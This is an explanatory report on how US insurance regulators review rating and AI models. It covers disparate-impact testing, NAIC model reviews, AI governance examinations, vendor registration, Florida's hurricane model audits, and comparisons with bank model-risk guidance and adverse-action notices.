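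In the third step, the insurer's explanation can be used to find an alternative. If renters cost more because they park on the street, the insurer could ask customers where they park. Suppose 45 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B park on the street, and the relativity for street parking is 1.25. The average relativities would be about 1.11 for group A and 1.06 for group B, and the gap would shrink from 7.7 to 4.7 percent. The new variable might also predict losses better, since it measures the supposed cause directly. Consumer Reports' *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024) described this step as a proactive duty to search for and adopt less discriminatory algorithms.

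Measuring the price gap between groups works just as well for a neural network as for a GLM, because it uses only the prices and the customers' groups. Finding the cause is harder when nobody can interpret the model, but an insurer can still retrain the network without a suspect input and compare the gap and the accuracy before and after. Even when the test results are good, New York expects a qualitative assessment in which the insurer explains how the system works and why its variables relate logically to a customer's risk.

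### What the NAIC leaves to the states

According to the draft manual that the NAIC published in June 2025, its model reviewers do no separate analysis of whether a model correlates with unlawful characteristics or has a disparate impact. The 2020 white paper listed disparate impact and proxies for protected groups among the topics outside its scope, which an NAIC committee might address later. A state that receives a favorable technical report on a model therefore still has to decide whether and how to test the model's effects on different groups.

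### Whether cost-based prices can be unfair

Insurers argue that rating laws already answer this question. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* calls cost-based pricing "fair discrimination" because safer customers pay less and prices that match risk help keep insurers solvent. It argues that a disparate impact standard conflicts with state laws that permit neutral underwriting rules, and that legislatures should decide which factors to ban. The trade group made a similar argument in a 2004 dispute over credit scores, saying that unfair discrimination and disparate impact "are not interchangeable terms" (Insurance Journal, 2004).

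The proxy example gives this argument some support. If the insurer charges only for expected losses, group A pays an average of $467 but costs $550. If the insurer dropped the renter variable, it would charge everyone $450, so group A would pay even less of its own costs and group B would make up the difference. A legislature might want that result, but a regulator who enforces only a cost-based standard would struggle to justify it. Colorado avoided NAMIC's objection about authority by passing a statute.

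Consumer advocates respond that cost-based variables can carry past discrimination into today's prices. If lenders once refused mortgages to a family because of its race, its children may be more likely to rent and have weaker credit, and an insurer may charge them more for both. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* reported average annual premiums for basic car insurance of $592 for drivers with excellent credit and $1,020 for drivers with poor credit, even if they had a perfect driving record. These figures compare drivers by credit level, so they don't show how much more any racial group pays.

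Discrimination can also affect the records that insurers use to predict costs. Suppose 20 percent of drivers in each of two equally large groups speed. Each speeder costs the insurer $600 a year and every other driver costs $400, so both groups cost an average of $440 per driver. If police ticket half of group A's speeders but a quarter of group B's, and the insurer bases its prices on tickets, ticketed drivers pay $600 and everyone else pays about $427. Group A pays an average of $444 and group B pays $436. The ticket surcharge is accurate, because every ticketed driver costs $600, but group A pays more than it costs.

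A regulator could detect this by comparing each group's losses with its premiums. For every dollar of premium, group A would have about 99 cents of losses and group B about $1.01. This test is based on the industry's view that prices should follow costs, and it checks whether they do for each group. Detecting a difference this small would take a lot of data, and the test would not satisfy advocates who object to charging people for costs that past discrimination created.

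In the survey by Cavanaugh and colleagues, four of the ten regulators thought insurers should compare profitability across groups of policyholders. Most did not think actuarial soundness alone settled their concerns about unfair discrimination, and one wrote that new statutes were needed. Ten responses are weak evidence of what regulators think nationally, especially since the nine states named in the responses accounted for about 9 percent of the country's personal insurance premiums.

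A review by the District of Columbia's insurance department may provide direct evidence about race and car insurance prices. When the survey appeared, the department was reviewing recent applications. It planned to examine credit scores, education, occupation, home ownership and marital status, and to propose legislation if it found they had led to unintentional bias.

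## Who reviews the models, before and after approval

A state insurance department may depend on one employee to review complicated pricing models. States can also get free help from a review team at the NAIC. According to the NAIC's draft manual of June 2025, they often sign up as a precaution, for example in case their own expert resigns. The project began in April 2018, and the following year NAIC staff and a consulting actuary developed a review process and set up a database for the states to share.

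### From submission to decision

Suppose an insurer files a gradient boosting machine for car insurance in a state that has 30 days to respond. The state's reviewer first searches the database for an earlier review of the same model. If there isn't one, the reviewer collects the material listed on the NAIC's checklist and asks the team for a review. The staff reply within two business days to say when they can finish, and the reviewer either accepts the date or withdraws the request.

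The staff send their report to the state, not to the insurer. The state's reviewer decides which of the report's concerns to raise and writes the objections. When the insurer replies, the staff assess the answers and list any high- or medium-priority questions that remain. The state then arranges a call with the insurer to settle those questions, and decides whether the model complies with state law.

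This process can run past a 30-day deadline. The staff aim to assess an insurer's replies within 30 days of receiving them. If the first report arrives on day 15 and the insurer answers the state's objections on day 25, the second assessment could arrive as late as day 55. Unless state law extends or pauses the deadline, the reviewer has to decide without the second assessment.

### A report without a verdict

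The report contains no recommendation to accept or reject the model or any of its variables. In late 2025 the NAIC (2025) reminded interested parties that the team does not approve models, including those from outside vendors. Without that reminder, a company might present a completed review as an endorsement.

This rule leaves the decision to officials who have legal authority and know their state's law. But it also prevents the people who have studied a model most closely from saying whether they would approve it. A state that rejects a model may have to defend its decision at a hearing. Under its template agreement, the NAIC promises only its best efforts to help, provided the state gives adequate notice and pays the expenses. It offers no warranty for the report.

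### A database for regulators only

The staff upload their reports to the database, and states can add their own reviews and correspondence. If a reviewer in one state finds that a model treats missing mileage as zero, reviewers in other states know to look for the same mistake, but they have to check their own version because an insurer may file a different one in each state. The staff used to write reports comparing two states' versions, but under the draft manual they do so only if someone is available within 30 days of the request.

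Any number of regulators from a participating state can use the database, but insurers and the public can't. Under the template agreement, the NAIC must try to resist subpoenas and other outside requests for a state's confidential material unless the state consents, but it may comply with a court order. The NAIC doesn't distribute a list of participating states.

### Who gets a review

The draft manual limits each state to two new models per calendar month and gives priority to states that have made fewer requests in the previous six months. For each new model, the team also reserves two later slots to assess the insurer's replies. It keeps at least four slots open each month for states with short deadlines. If all 50 states used their full allowance, the team would have 100 first reviews and up to 200 follow-ups every month. The manual doesn't give the number of reviewers, but these limits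 suggest the team can handle far fewer reviews than that.

The staff normally review models only from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors that operate in at least ten states. This makes sense for a small team, since a mistake in one of these models can affect customers across the country. But a state without a modeling expert gets little help reviewing a small local insurer's model. The manual allows exceptions for new products and innovative methods, so a start-up's neural network might qualify, but a small company's badly built GLM probably wouldn't.

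The task force that adopted the revised manual in November 2025 was also meant to check the queue every quarter. If it finds that states need more reviews, it looks for efficiencies or other resources before its chair raises NAIC staffing with the parent committee.

### How long approval takes

The best recent figures on review speed cover rate filings in general, most of which may never reach the NAIC's team. ZestyAI, an analytics company, studied 20,183 home, car and commercial property filings that states approved in the 12 months to May 8, 2026. Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026) reported that 44 percent drew at least one objection, which added a median of 38 days. The share was 53.2 percent for home, 50.7 percent for personal car and 34.3 percent for commercial property. Regulators sent more than 35,000 objection letters, or about four for each filing that drew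 any.

A rate change takes less than a day in Wisconsin and a median of 252 days in California, according to Insurance Edge's *The latest report from ZestyAI for you* (2026). Nobody could review a model with 1,000 decision trees in less than a day, so some of the fastest approvals probably involve little examination of any model.

Recamara reports in *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds* that car insurance filings took a median of 52 days when regulators objected and 9 days when they didn't. Objections may cause only part of this difference, because complicated filings would take longer to review anyway, and the states that object most may also be slow for other reasons. ZestyAI found that the state affects approval times more than the type of insurance does. Its study left out filings that states rejected or insurers withdrew.

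Bryan Rehor, a ZestyAI director, told Insurance Journal that delay makes price increases larger. In Rehor's example, an insurer that needs a 9 percent increase will need 15 percent if the filing stalls for a year. This would be true if costs rose by about 5.5 percent during that year, since

$$1.09 \times 1.055 \approx 1.15$$

But an insurer that got its 9 percent on time would need another 5.5 percent a year later, so its customers would end up at the same price. With the delay, customers pay less for a year and then face one large increase instead of two smaller ones. The insurer bears the cost of the delay, which could matter a great deal if it is short of money.

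Slow review can also affect which models insurers choose. ZestyAI says that insurers have responded by filing simpler rates, which pass review faster but may be less accurate. This partly benefits regulators who want readable models, but it would be a poor result if insurers avoided a more accurate model that they could explain. ZestyAI recommends answering predictable questions in the first submission, which is also what the NAIC's checklists are for.

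### What the Allstate case shows about review

Approval times don't show whether reviewers catch bad models. Allstate's 2013 Maryland filing offers a rare way to check, because it included data on individual customers. The Markup and Consumer Reports analyzed that data in 2020.

Suppose a customer paid $3,000 and the new price, based on expected costs, should have been $2,000. The plan capped discounts at half a percent, so the customer would have saved only $15. The plan applied this cap in the last step of the calculation, so a reviewer who checked only the relativities could have found them all accurate and missed the unfairness.

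Maryland's regulators caught the problem, and four other states also rejected Allstate's retention plan. Ten states approved Allstate plans, but the customer data couldn't show whether they had missed the same problem, because it covered only Maryland. It also recorded the prices Allstate proposed there, not the prices customers paid.

The NAIC had no review team or database in 2013. If it had, a reviewer in another state could have read about Maryland's objections before approving a similar plan. The chart of premium changes that the NAIC now requests would also help, because a reviewer would easily notice a large group of customers whose premiums all fell by exactly half a percent.

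Journalists, however, would learn nothing from the database. Their analysis of the Maryland plan appeared seven years after Allstate submitted it. A state could let outsiders check its work sooner by publishing customer-level results with names and addresses removed, as long as nobody could identify the customers from the remaining details.

### Supervision after approval

A filing describes a model at the time of submission, but an insurer may use it for years afterward. Insurers also use models that don't set prices, such as those that detect fraud or help settle claims.

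In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Like the NAIC's model laws, it takes effect only in states that issue it. It covers how an insurer manages its AI systems, not how a particular model calculates a price. The insurer's controls and processes for responsible AI use form its *AIS Program*, which can include governance, risk management and oversight of outside suppliers.

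State officials can check these controls during a *market conduct examination*, which covers how an insurer treats its customers, or a financial examination, which covers whether it can meet its obligations. The NAIC has drafted questions for both, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the working group changed the name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

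Regulators can choose which of its four exhibits to use. The table follows version 5.0, which appears in the meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of its AI systems and a list of its models | Models that affect consumers directly, by type and area of business |
| B | An account of its AIS Program | The board's role, independent testing, tracking of complaints |
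| C | Details of each high-risk model | Version number, limitations, date of the last test, action by regulators |
| D | The data its models use | Aerial images, facial recognition, social media, voice analysis |

Exhibit C is the closest to a rate filing, but its 15 items don't include the formula or a rational explanation for each variable. The insurer describes how it tests the model for accuracy, unfair discrimination and *drift* (a decline in performance as conditions change), and states whether it can modify the model.

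The insurer decides which models count as high-risk, so a regulator needs to check the classification. The supplement bases the classification on *inherent risk*, meaning the risk before any safeguards. Suppose a model recommends claim payments, and the insurer classifies it as moderate-risk because an employee approves each payment. The employee is a safeguard, so the insurer should have classified the model as if nobody checked its recommendations. A regulator can find cases like this by asking for the full list of models and the insurer's risk assessments.

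The supplement also defines *material* by a financial threshold that the regulator or the insurer can set. An error that overcharges 10,000 customers by $50 each costs them $500,000 in total, which a large insurer might treat as immaterial. Version 5.0 reduces this problem by counting models that directly affect consumers separately from those with a material financial impact.

### What insurers objected to

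Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticized the project before the pilot. The American Council of Life Insurers wrote in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025) that it wanted a tool that avoided unnecessary complexity and protected confidentiality. In December 2025, regulators spent a half-day session discussing such comments and editing the draft on screen, according to the NAIC's minutes (2025).

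Insurers also had reason to worry about how regulators would use their answers. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* described a pilot request as partly a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what examiners look at later. The draft supplement confirms this by telling regulators that the answers should affect the timing and extent of any further work.

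The later drafts met some of the industry's concerns. An insurer can suggest submitting an existing inventory instead of filling in Exhibit A, and regulators may accept answers the insurer has already given to another state. The NAIC also clarified its definitions and added an example of when a regulator should stop after Exhibit A. If an examination concerns only claims and the insurer's AI use falls outside its scope, the examiners can return to their ordinary handbook.

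But the NAIC still included familiar models. In Version 5.0, it describes GLMs as a form of machine learning that can also discriminate unfairly, and it asks insurers to count them separately. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope had broadened. An insurer that prices only with GLMs therefore can't leave Exhibit A blank, though a regulator can decide from the separate counts that no further questions are necessary.

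### The pilot and the planned vote

Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the supplement in March 2026. They used it in market conduct examinations, financial examinations and analyses, and general inquiries, according to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Hilton had reported that ten insurers were due to take part.

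The NAIC left little time to learn from the pilot's results. In the summer, some states had not yet sent any questions because they were waiting for scheduled examinations, according to minutes (NAIC, 2026). The pilot and the survey of participating companies were due to run through September, but the working group had prepared version 5.0 by the end of August. It planned to use the remaining feedback for version 6.0 in October, with 14 days for public comment.

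The working group aimed to finish before a vote at the Fall National Meeting, which the NAIC scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas (*Events & Meetings*, 2026). It is unclear whether the members adopted the supplement there. In the meantime, states can question insurers about AI, since the NAIC (2026) stated that the pilot did not prevent them from taking other action.

### Evidence that the controls work

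An insurer can answer every question about its internal policies without showing that anyone follows them. At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, argued that regulators should ask what the insurer did when a check found a problem, such as limiting the model's use or adding human review. The minutes summarize him as saying that "a dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence". To show human oversight, a company should be able to produce a case in which someone challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

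Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that he had not seen much documentation. Most of what he heard came in conversation, and the most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop. AM Best doesn't formally collect data on AI governance, so this is only one analyst's impression, but it suggests that examiners should ask for records.

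Imsirovic also warned that a system can change even if its model does not. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI models carried out simulated cyberattacks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by 59 percent without any retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving how a company uses it.

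A pricing model can change in a similar way. If a supplier of aerial photographs switches to a sharper camera, a roof-scoring network with the same weights may start to detect small defects and give more houses poor scores. An examiner could first run the sample records from the original filing through the current system. Different results would mean that the insurer had changed the model or its data processing. If the results matched, the examiner could compare recent customers' scores with those in the filing and ask the insurer to explain any large shift.

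## Examining models that belong to outside vendors

An insurer may not know how every part of its pricing works, because many insurers buy scores from other companies. A vendor might supply a roof score based on aerial photographs, a score based on credit records, or an estimate of hurricane losses. The insurer receives a number for each house or driver, but the vendor may keep the formula secret.

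Suppose a home insurer buys a roof score and finds that houses in the worst band cost it 20 percent more in claims than its GLM predicts from their other characteristics. With enough claims, this supports a relativity of 1.20. But the insurer can't tell a regulator which features of a roof lower the score, and it may not notice when the vendor updates the model. If an update moves a house into the worst band, the owner pays more, although neither the roof nor the filed rating plan has changed.

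### What a filing contains about a sub-model

The NAIC's 2020 paper calls a model of this kind a *sub-model*, because its output is an input to the insurer's model. The insurer gives the regulator the vendor's name and the sub-model's name and version. The regulator checks whether the state has approved the sub-model before and, if so, whether that was the same version. An earlier approval can shorten the review but doesn't guarantee another, since the law may have changed or later insurance claims may have contradicted the model's predictions.

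The insurer can also put the regulator in touch with an expert at the vendor. If the vendor's model produces a score, the insurer lists the variables that go into it and the sources of the data. A regulator can check the list for prohibited characteristics and for variables the insurer already uses elsewhere in its pricing. If a roof score depends partly on the roof's age and the insurer also has a surcharge for old roofs, some customers may pay twice for the same risk. The list doesn't show how much each variable matters, so a regulator who wants to know has to ask the vendor.

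Some vendors file their models directly with the state, which keeps the formula from both the insurer and competitors. But state secrecy laws differ, and if one state released the formula, competitors everywhere could read it.

### Why Florida audits hurricane models

Florida has the most developed system for examining secret models. It uses the system for hurricane models, which simulate thousands of years of storms. One component of the model generates the storms, and others calculate the wind at each house, the damage, and the insured loss. If a house suffers $30 million of losses over 50,000 simulated years, its expected loss is

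$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 600$$

dollars a year.

An insurer can't easily check that figure against its own claims. A storm that destroys a $300,000 house once in 500 years also costs $600 a year on average, but 30 years of records have about a 94 percent chance of containing no such storm. Including records from more houses helps less than including more cars does in car insurance, because one hurricane damages thousands of houses at once. A regulator therefore has to judge the science and the software as well as the results.

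In 1995 Florida's legislature created a commission of experts to examine outside vendors' hurricane models. The Florida Statutes section *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* requires home insurers to estimate hurricane losses in their rate filings using methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable. Insurers may not adjust those methods or models. The state's insurance regulator still decides whether to accept the rates.

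The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) sets out 38 standards that a hurricane model has to meet. The commission revises them every two years.

| Group | Number of standards | Example of what the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | The qualifications of the people who built the model |
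| Meteorology | 6 | How often storms of each strength reach land |
| Statistics | 6 | Whether the model reproduces losses from known hurricanes |
| Vulnerability | 4 | How much damage a given wind does to each type of building |
| Actuarial | 8 | Whether expected losses vary logically with risk |
| Computing | 10 | Whether the code does what the documents describe |

Most standards come with two sets of questions. The developer answers the *disclosures* in a written submission, which the commission publishes if it accepts the model. The *audit items* cover trade secrets, which the developer shows to reviewers in person. If the commission decides that the public needs more information about one model, it must require the same information from every developer, so that no company has to reveal more than its competitors.

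The commission explains that developers had refused to discuss trade secrets at its public meetings, where competitors could listen or obtain the transcript. The developers were willing to reveal all their trade secrets if the information stayed confidential and under their control.

### The visit

The commission sends a Professional Team of outside experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. Before visiting, the team writes to the developer with a list of issues to discuss. On site, the team can inspect the data and code, and it supervises test runs of the model. This supervision guards against a developer recalibrating the model just to make its results look good.

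The team also does what the commission calls *Code Dives*. It picks a feature, such as a change in how the model calculates wind, and traces it from the written requirement through the design and code to the tests. The developer must state whether two runs with the same inputs and random seeds give the same losses, which is a basic condition for reproducibility.

Some of the required tests need no access to the code. The commission specifies imaginary houses and has each developer calculate their losses. One is a wood-frame house built in 1980 with a gable roof and unprotected windows and doors. Another has the same insured value but was built in 2007, with a hip roof, metal straps holding the roof to the walls, and protected openings. If the model predicted higher losses for the second house at the same location, the developer would need to explain why. A state could test roof scores the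 same way, by giving every vendor the same set of photographs.

Strict rules protect the developer's trade secrets. Reviewers take notes in a workbook or on the developer's materials, and the developer removes any workbook pages that contain trade secrets. Staff keep those pages in a sealed envelope, and everyone attests that they have deleted the secret material from their computers. The team then publishes a report on compliance with each standard, marking where it has removed secret information.

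The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk's hurricane model indicates the effort involved. The team spent four days on site in March 2025, and the report also covers April 3. Verisk's participants included software engineers, an information security manager and an external peer reviewer.

### The vote and what follows

The commission first discusses the trade secrets in a closed meeting, where staff open the envelope. The developer hands out numbered copies of its slides and collects them before anyone leaves. State law requires a recording of the meeting but exempts it from public release. The commission can't vote in the closed meeting, so it returns to a public session, where the developer explains how the model meets each standard and the members vote by roll call. A model must meet every standard to pass, and the developer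 has 30 days to appeal if it fails.

Developers had until November 1, 2026 to enter the review under the 2025 standards, and the commission plans to vote between May and July 2027. Acceptance expires on November 1, 2029, but insurers can use an accepted model in filings for another 120 days. Six organizations had models accepted under the previous standards. New versions can differ substantially from old ones. According to Insurance Journal, the version that Karen Clark & Company submitted under those previous standards added two years of climate and hurricane data and changed how the model estimates damage to manufactured homes.

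If a developer discovers that its clients are using a model that differs in any way from the accepted one, it must notify the commission without delay. The commission sorts the differences by their effect on expected losses in each ZIP Code and on estimates of extreme losses. For example, if the accepted model gives a ZIP Code an expected loss of $2.00 per $1,000 of coverage and the clients' version gives $2.01, the 0.5 percent difference is within the 1 percent limit for minor differences, but a result of $2.05 would exceed it. Even a difference with no effect on losses requires an explanation.

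### How much acceptance means

The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and points out that accuracy can't mean matching known facts exactly. It also reviews each model separately. Two accepted models could therefore predict quite different losses for the same house, and an insurer might choose the one that supports the price it wants.

The process also depends on having enough experts. On November 1, 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The remaining members included a structural engineer and two actuaries. The Professional Team had 11 members, three of them meteorologists, but the team doesn't vote.

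If a contract with a supplier forbids the developer to disclose something, the developer leaves it out of the closed meeting. A commission member could then vote on a model without having seen all of it.

The 2025 standards are the first to include separate rules for AI. Developers must document where they use AI in the model, what data they trained it on and how they measure its effectiveness. Another standard covers AI that helps write the software, and requires checks for errors, named people responsible for oversight and a policy on acceptable uses. Neither standard requires a developer to explain how a neural network reaches its results. The standard on AI within the model also doesn't require public disclosures, so outsiders may learn little beyond the developer's claim that it complies.

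### California's wildfire models

California's procedure settles less. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*, the insurance department decides what information about a model a rate application must include before the insurer submits a complete application. Developers therefore know in advance what they will have to reveal, but the department still has to judge the model when an insurer relies on it to change rates.

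The California Department of Insurance issued the first determination, for Verisk's wildfire model, on July 24, 2025, according to its *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025). The consumer group Consumer Watchdog was a party to the case. The department issued another a week later, for Karen Clark & Company's model.

Consumer Watchdog (2024) objected to the proposed rule because it didn't require anyone to approve a model or show that it was reliable and unbiased. The group also argued that the procedure would keep information private in violation of Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure under which California regulates rates. The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) partly addresses the first objection by providing technical guidelines and test cases for judging whether a model's projections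 are reliable. But this procedure uses the checklist to determine what information the developer should supply, whereas Florida's standards are a test that a model can fail.

The procedure is voluntary. According to the California Department of Insurance (2025), it can cover models that set different prices for different customers as well as disaster models, although wildfire models have priority. A vendor could use it for a roof score.

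### A national register of vendors

Florida and California each deal with a few large models. The NAIC has been working on a framework for all kinds of outside data and models. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, according to NAIC minutes (2025).

The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), published for comment in December, would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their products. Seven months later, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) made registration voluntary and covered fewer uses.

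| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Types of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Uses | Any with a direct effect on consumers, such as pricing, claims, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Required before use | Voluntary, in a registry run by the NAIC |
| Filing the data or model | If the state asks for it | In the insurer's filing or separately by the vendor, as the regulator requests |
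| Penalty for withholding information | The state may disallow the model | The state may bar insurers from using the data or model |

When a vendor registers, it names its owners and responsible officers and lists the insurers that have bought its products. It describes how it manages its data and models, along with each model's purpose, inputs, limitations and validation. It should also explain how consumers can see and correct their records. Regulators can then request more detail, such as test results, checks for bias and logs of changes.

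Every year, a senior leader with technical expertise must attest that these controls work and that the vendor's products comply with the law in each state where insurers use them. Legal compliance is hard to promise because it depends partly on the insurer. For example, charging 20 percent more for a poor roof score may be lawful if the insurer's losses support the increase, but if another insurer charges 60 percent more for the same vendor's score without evidence, its price is probably unfairly discriminatory.

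Insurers remain responsible for the prices they charge. They have to test whether a model suits their own customers, monitor it, and make sure their contracts give them and the regulator the information they need.

Vendors must also report material changes to a model or dataset, but the NAIC doesn't define "material". A change that barely affects the average price can still raise some customers' prices sharply. If an update moves 3 percent of houses into a band with a 20 percent surcharge, the average price rises by only 0.6 percent. For scores, regulators could ask vendors to report how many customers an update moves from one band to another.

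### What the industry objected to

The American Council of Life Insurers' *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) called the December draft unnecessary because insurers were already responsible for complying with the law. It said the council knew of no insurance code that let regulators create a vendor registration system. It also warned that vendors with customers in many industries might stop selling to insurers, and that small insurers would have less power to persuade vendors to register. It suggested a voluntary scheme limited to vendors of AI models.

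AHIP, which represents health insurers, warned in the same set of letters that most states treat filings with the insurance department as public records, and that the confidentiality rules for examinations don't cover vendors. It also wanted an exemption for suppliers of general-purpose AI models.

The American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology companies, argued that fixed compliance costs would drive out small vendors and leave the market to a few large ones. It wrote that more than half of the states already let outside vendors file models for personal insurance directly, and that the rest could simply do the same. It also proposed exempting several kinds of vendor, including those that serve only five to ten insurers and those with certain data-security certifications. These exemptions would be hard to justify, because five large insurers can have millions of customers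 between them, and a data-security certification does not show that a vendor's score predicts losses.

By March, regulators were considering changes that might narrow the registration requirements, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). The July version gave the industry much of what it wanted, including voluntary registration. But regulators kept data vendors in the framework, despite life insurers' request to remove them, and kept the power to bar a product if its vendor withholds information. That power avoids much of the objection about legal authority, because a state that can't give orders to a vendor can still tell an insurer that its filing lacks support.

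The NAIC also changed how it would handle confidential information. The registry would share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the authority to protect it, so some states may need new laws before they can see it. The July version is still a proposal, and the NAIC describes it as the first phase of a broader framework.

### Public filing, confidential filing or audit

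| Arrangement | What the regulator can examine | What competitors can see | Who can check a price years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public filing | What the vendor is willing to publish | The whole filing | Anyone, if it includes the full model |
| Confidential filing | The documents and any model files that the vendor supplies | Little or nothing, if state law protects the filing | The regulator, if it has the full model |
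| Expert audit | Code, data and supervised tests | The public submission and report | The vendor, or a regulator with its help |

An audit like Florida's shows the regulator the most while still protecting the vendor. Reviewers can ask a question, see the answer in the code and then test it, which they can't do with documents alone. Florida's experience suggests that companies will show a great deal when they trust the protections. Verisk, for example, has had models accepted there since 1996. This is some evidence against the R Street Institute's fear that worries about secrecy would drive suppliers away. But Florida has unusual leverage, because a developer whose model fails can't sell it to home insurers for their hurricane rate filings.

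Auditing every vendor's score would be expensive. If six experts spent four days on each of 200 scores, the visits alone would take 4,800 working days, or about 20 experts working full time for a year. States could share that cost by accepting one another's audits and reserve audits for the scores that affect the most customers. A confidential filing would be enough for many of the others, especially if the vendor included a working copy of the model for the regulator to test.

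An audit also leaves the regulator with little to consult afterward, because reviewers return or delete the secret material. In a later dispute over a roof score, the state would have to rely on the vendor to have kept the right version and to run it honestly. A state could avoid this by having the vendor deposit a sealed copy of each audited version, to be opened only in a dispute.

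## How lending, medicine and EU law require AI to be explained

When a US insurer files a price, it explains its model to an official who may be able to block the price. Banks, medical device makers and companies in the European Union also have to explain their models, but often to different people, at a different stage or in less detail. Comparing these rules means asking what the company submits, who receives it, whether this happens before the model is in use, what the company has to explain, and what it has to do when the model changes.

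### Banks examine their own models

US banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to estimate losses and to look for money laundering. Each bank documents and tests its own models rather than filing them for approval, and federal supervisors can review that work when they examine the bank.

The main guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models used to be a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

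A bank that follows the guidance *validates* each important model, normally before using it. Its own staff or outside experts assess whether the design makes sense and compare the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3 percent of borrowers would default and 5 percent did, the bank would consider adjusting or rebuilding it. The people who challenge a model should be independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get it changed.

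Banks have to explain less than insurers do. Under the NAIC's checklists, an insurer gives a rational explanation for every variable in a GLM or tree-based model. A bank can examine the theory behind its model. If that is impractical, it can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. It also decides how closely to examine each model, based on the model's complexity, its purpose and how much business depends on it.

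A bank can change a model without anyone's approval. In an urgent case, it can start using a model before finishing validation, though it should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance leaves the frequency to the bank.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. A state insurance official who gets no answer may be able to reject the insurer's filing, but banks don't submit a similar filing to their examiners.

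The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Banks have to use their general risk management to decide on suitable controls for these systems. The agencies plan to request information about these systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Reasons for a refused loan

Refused applicants have their own right to an explanation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. The lender must give specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the main reasons and must be factors the lender actually considered. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low.

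Suppose a lender awards points for four factors and requires a total of 200. One applicant gets 180.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 55 | 85 |
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Debt compared with income | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 180 | 200 | 250 |

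The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. If this lender gives two reasons, the first method produces the share of card limits in use (30 points below) and the length of credit history (15 below). The second produces the share of card limits in use (35 below) and late payments (25 below). The applicant's second reason therefore depends on the method, even though the model and the refusal are the same.

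Neither notice has to include the points or tell the applicant how much card debt to pay off. Neither shows whether people who use most of their card limits default more often, or whether the lender tried 1,000 other factors before choosing these four. An account of the whole model could cover all of this, but it wouldn't tell this applicant why she was 20 points short unless someone put her details into it.

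With a table of points, the lender can work out the reasons by subtraction. With a neural network, it needs a separate method such as Shapley values, and it again has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. If the method attributes the decision to a factor that the network didn't use, the lender will send the applicant a false reason. A regulator misled by an insurer's unfaithful plot can at least ask for another one, but the applicant has only the notice.

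The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has applied this duty to AI. Under its ruling, described in FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders are responsible for the notices even when another company supplies the model. The duty comes from the act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that ruling.

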